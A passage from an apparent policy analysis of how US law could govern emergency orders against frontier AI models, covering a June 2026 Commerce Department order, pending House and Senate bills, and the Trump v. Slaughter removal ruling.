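Taking comments after a directive is issued would partly make up for the lack of deliberation and stated reasons. In June 2026, for instance, people whom nobody had consulted about Anthropic's models could have commented. Just Security notes that many allied governments already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when Commerce cut off their access. Commerce may have thought the danger outweighed that harm, but it would have had to say so in response to the comments.

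Inviting public comment after an order takes effect does not delay the order, though government staff must later spend time on replies. But officials who have defended an order in public are less likely to change it than officials who have only a draft. By the time officials consider the comments, companies will also have lost customers or rebuilt their products. Commenters can say little about evidence they are not allowed to see, so the procedure works badly unless the government also publishes its reasons.

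### Published reasons with a classified annex

Requiring officials to give reasons for an order slows action the least, because they can start doing so after the order takes effect. They would write an unclassified summary for the public and put details that are dangerous to publish in an annex for congressional committees.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, would require the commerce secretary to report emergency orders against frontier models to Congress. Within three days of an order, the secretary would have to send it and its basis to the Judiciary Committee in each chamber and the two committees that oversee commerce. The submission would have to be unclassified as far as practicable. The secretary would also have to publish final orders and, if they were redacted, describe the kind of material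 removed and justify removing it.

The bill does not require the initial, provisional orders to be published, and they can last up to 45 days, although the secretary would have to publish his reasons if he rescinded one. A company could release the order itself, but it might prefer to stay quiet if it was negotiating with the government.

Officials who write the public summary of a directive can put everything embarrassing in the unpublished annex. Congress could have the Government Accountability Office or an inspector general compare the two and report whether the summary is fair. In 2015, Congress required the government to review significant opinions of the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and to publish a summary when it could not release the text. Those judges had already written down their reasons, but a president who changes his mind during a phone call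 may have nothing on paper. A requirement to publish the reasons for a directive would therefore work only if the president first had to write them down.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) considers whether people accept the power of AI systems and their owners. Where nobody can explain each output of a system, he recommends stable public principles, short letters of reasons for serious decisions, and a predictable way to have decisions reviewed. A government that cannot fully explain decisions based on classified tests could similarly keep the test questions secret but publish what kind of result leads to a restriction. Developers could then plan, and legislators could ask whether officials had followed their own standard.

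### A statute written before the emergency

The most thorough remedy is for Congress to pass a standing statute that sets out in advance who may act against a frontier model, on what grounds, for how long and with what review. This improves authorization because legislators have voted on the power itself, and it improves equal treatment because they set the standard before knowing which company it will affect. Officials can act as quickly as the statute allows, but only after Congress has passed it.

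Mark Warner's bill, which Ted Cruz blocked on September 29, 2026, would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. It would have required frontier developers to adopt safety plans and to provide the 45 days' access before release and the incident reports that the accord's drafters left out. Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible", according to Roll Call.

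Early access could prevent some emergencies by alerting officials to a danger while the model is still in the laboratory, but only if they have enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about another proposal, under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If a developer may release its model once the evaluation deadline passes, a slow evaluator has little effect. The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

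Cruz, who described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". His complaint about Commerce was reasonable, since Warner was proposing to give more power to the department that had sent the June letter.

Judges could review an order before or after the government issues it. Requiring a judge's permission first, as police usually do for a search warrant, gives a company strong protection against a false alarm, but a judge without technical staff has to decide quickly about a model that specialists disagree over. Reviewing the order afterwards lets the government act faster, but the company loses business while it waits for a ruling.

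#### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft bill

On June 10, 2026, two days before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a law stronger than Trump's June order. He wanted qualified third parties to test frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other risks. He also wanted a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he compared this system with the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they can carry passengers.

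Amodei has an interest in the rules because he runs one of the companies they would govern. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion is fair, since a large company can afford tests that a new competitor cannot, but the law he proposes could still be good.

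In October, critics objected to a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators and that Politico had published. The draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves and bar Commerce from ever setting standards for them.

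Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. That would explain the change since June, although Amodei had not asked for the power to block models to be exempt from judicial review. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the part on state laws because it was "not precise enough". The draft is also the most complete example so far of the kind of role for judges that Cruz might accept, and it shows how much their review depends on what the statute requires them to weigh.

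#### The House plans

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act before facing a hearing. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also need ongoing checks by a licensed verifier. The verifier would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

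A new under secretary for AI security would write the detailed rules through notice and comment, mostly within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for creating this job in a single line of its definitions. The commerce secretary would choose the under secretary without a Senate vote, and the bill authorizes no money and no special power to hire experts. An earlier draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. If the office has few staff, it may not be able to act quickly or carefully.

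On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version but not yet the full text, Targeted News Service reported. The same day, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer said they were publishing the outline before the bill to get advice from experts and others, a step the drafters of the September accord did not take.

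The two House plans differ most clearly over state powers. Jacobs wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, states could not impose their own duties on developers for transparency, auditing or incident reporting about catastrophic risks. That would displace laws that elected legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed, so even a statute with good emergency procedures can lose some democratic legitimacy. The Act's supporters can answer that Congress is entitled to set one national rule and would do so by an open vote.

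Legislators also disagree about who should give emergency orders. A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). All these bills expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

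### Whether Congress can protect a board from the president

If the president can fire the members of an AI safety board, they may decide as he wishes. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of some commissions from removal unless they had done something wrong, and Congress had that power for 91 years.

The Court overruled that decision on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a 6–3 majority that such protection is unconstitutional for the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains.

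The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. In *Trump v. Cook*, it did not let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor, Vastly Expands Presidential Removal Authority* (2026) says this suggests that the Fed has a special constitutional status. But the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case.

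Congress therefore almost certainly cannot protect members of a board like Warner's from being fired by the president. Setting enforceable standards for private companies is executive power on any ordinary reading, and it is close to what the Federal Trade Commission does. Roberts accepted that some offices hold no executive power. McGraw Hill's *Trump v. Slaughter Supreme Court Ruling Explained* (2026) notes that he gave the Federal Reserve's board and specialized courts such as the Tax Court as examples. Congress might be able to create a similar tribunal to hear companies' appeals against Commerce, though judges might not treat it like the Tax Court.

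Congress could also divide the work by placing a body that only tests models and publishes results in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office. That body could not issue orders, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. Ordinary federal judges are the safest choice for independence, since they serve for life and the president cannot fire them. *Slaughter* therefore strengthens Cruz's case for giving judges a role.

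Requiring the president to explain a removal to Congress would be a weaker protection. Federal law already requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, but Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving either.

Defenders of *Slaughter* can use Kagan's argument that voters know whom to blame for what a president controls, but the argument holds only if the president directs the board openly.

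### A thought experiment: June 2026 under the FRONTIER Act

The right-hand column is a thought experiment in which Congress had passed the July text of the FRONTIER Act well before June 2026, the new office was working, and Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5 reached Washington on June 11. The bill was not law, and nobody has used its procedures.

| | What happened | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
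| Who decides | Commerce Secretary Lutnick, with a reported but unconfirmed White House role | Lutnick, after consulting the under secretary for AI security, whose consent he does not need |
| Standard | Unclear from the letter | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Chance to fix the problem first | 90 minutes, by one account | Notice and a chance to respond, unless Lutnick explains in writing why the danger cannot wait |
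| Start of the order | Friday, June 12 | The same day, if necessary |
| What Congress gets | Four members write to ask for an explanation on June 18 | The order and its preliminary basis by June 15 |
| Appeal | Private talks with officials | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request |
| End of the order | June 30, when Commerce chose to lift it | July 27 at the latest, unless Lutnick issues a final order |

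Lutnick could have acted just as quickly under the bill. He would have needed only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order, not a finished technical assessment. The order could have covered American users too, or only certain uses, so he could have addressed a flaw in the safeguards without treating foreigners' access as an export.

But he would have needed to show a much more definite danger. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Help with a cyber weapon counts if it is "not publicly available". David Sacks's description of the jailbreak might meet this standard, but Anthropic's account, in which the model found a few minor, known flaws, would not.

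Even this definition leaves part of the dispute open. Anthropic argued that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The bill exempts information available from public sources, but not if the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could still have argued that help from GPT-5.5 was "publicly available" under the main definition, while Commerce could have answered that Congress did not want the availability of one dangerous model to exempt another.

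If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on Monday, June 15, it would have been entitled to a decision by July 15. Lutnick would have had to show the company all the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order, though he could have chosen the hearing officer. Anthropic could also have asked him to rescind the order and received an answer within 14 days. He would have had to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, which would have left him less room to bargain for promises about future models. To keep the restriction, he would have had to make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding.

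The weakest part is judicial review. Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except to hear claims that the act itself or the secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. That exception does not clearly cover a claim that he used a valid power to punish a company for its speech. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued Commerce on June 23, would probably have had to wait for a final order. The federal district court in Washington could then have set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful, and the company could have appealed to the D.C. Circuit.

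Anthropic's October draft, by contrast, would have required Commerce to get a judge's order before blocking the model. That might have prevented a mistaken shutdown, but a real attack could have begun while the court was hearing the case. Warner's board would have had access to Fable 5 from about April 25, 45 days before its June 9 launch. Early access might not have helped, since Anthropic said government testers had tried the model before release and found no universal jailbreak.

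The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also tried to stop officials from going around its procedure. That procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other restriction imposed substantially on that ground. But if Lutnick had written in Commerce's June letter that he was worried about Chinese access to American technology, and had not mentioned a catastrophe, he could have argued that ordinary export controls still applied. A judge would then have had to decide what his real reason was.
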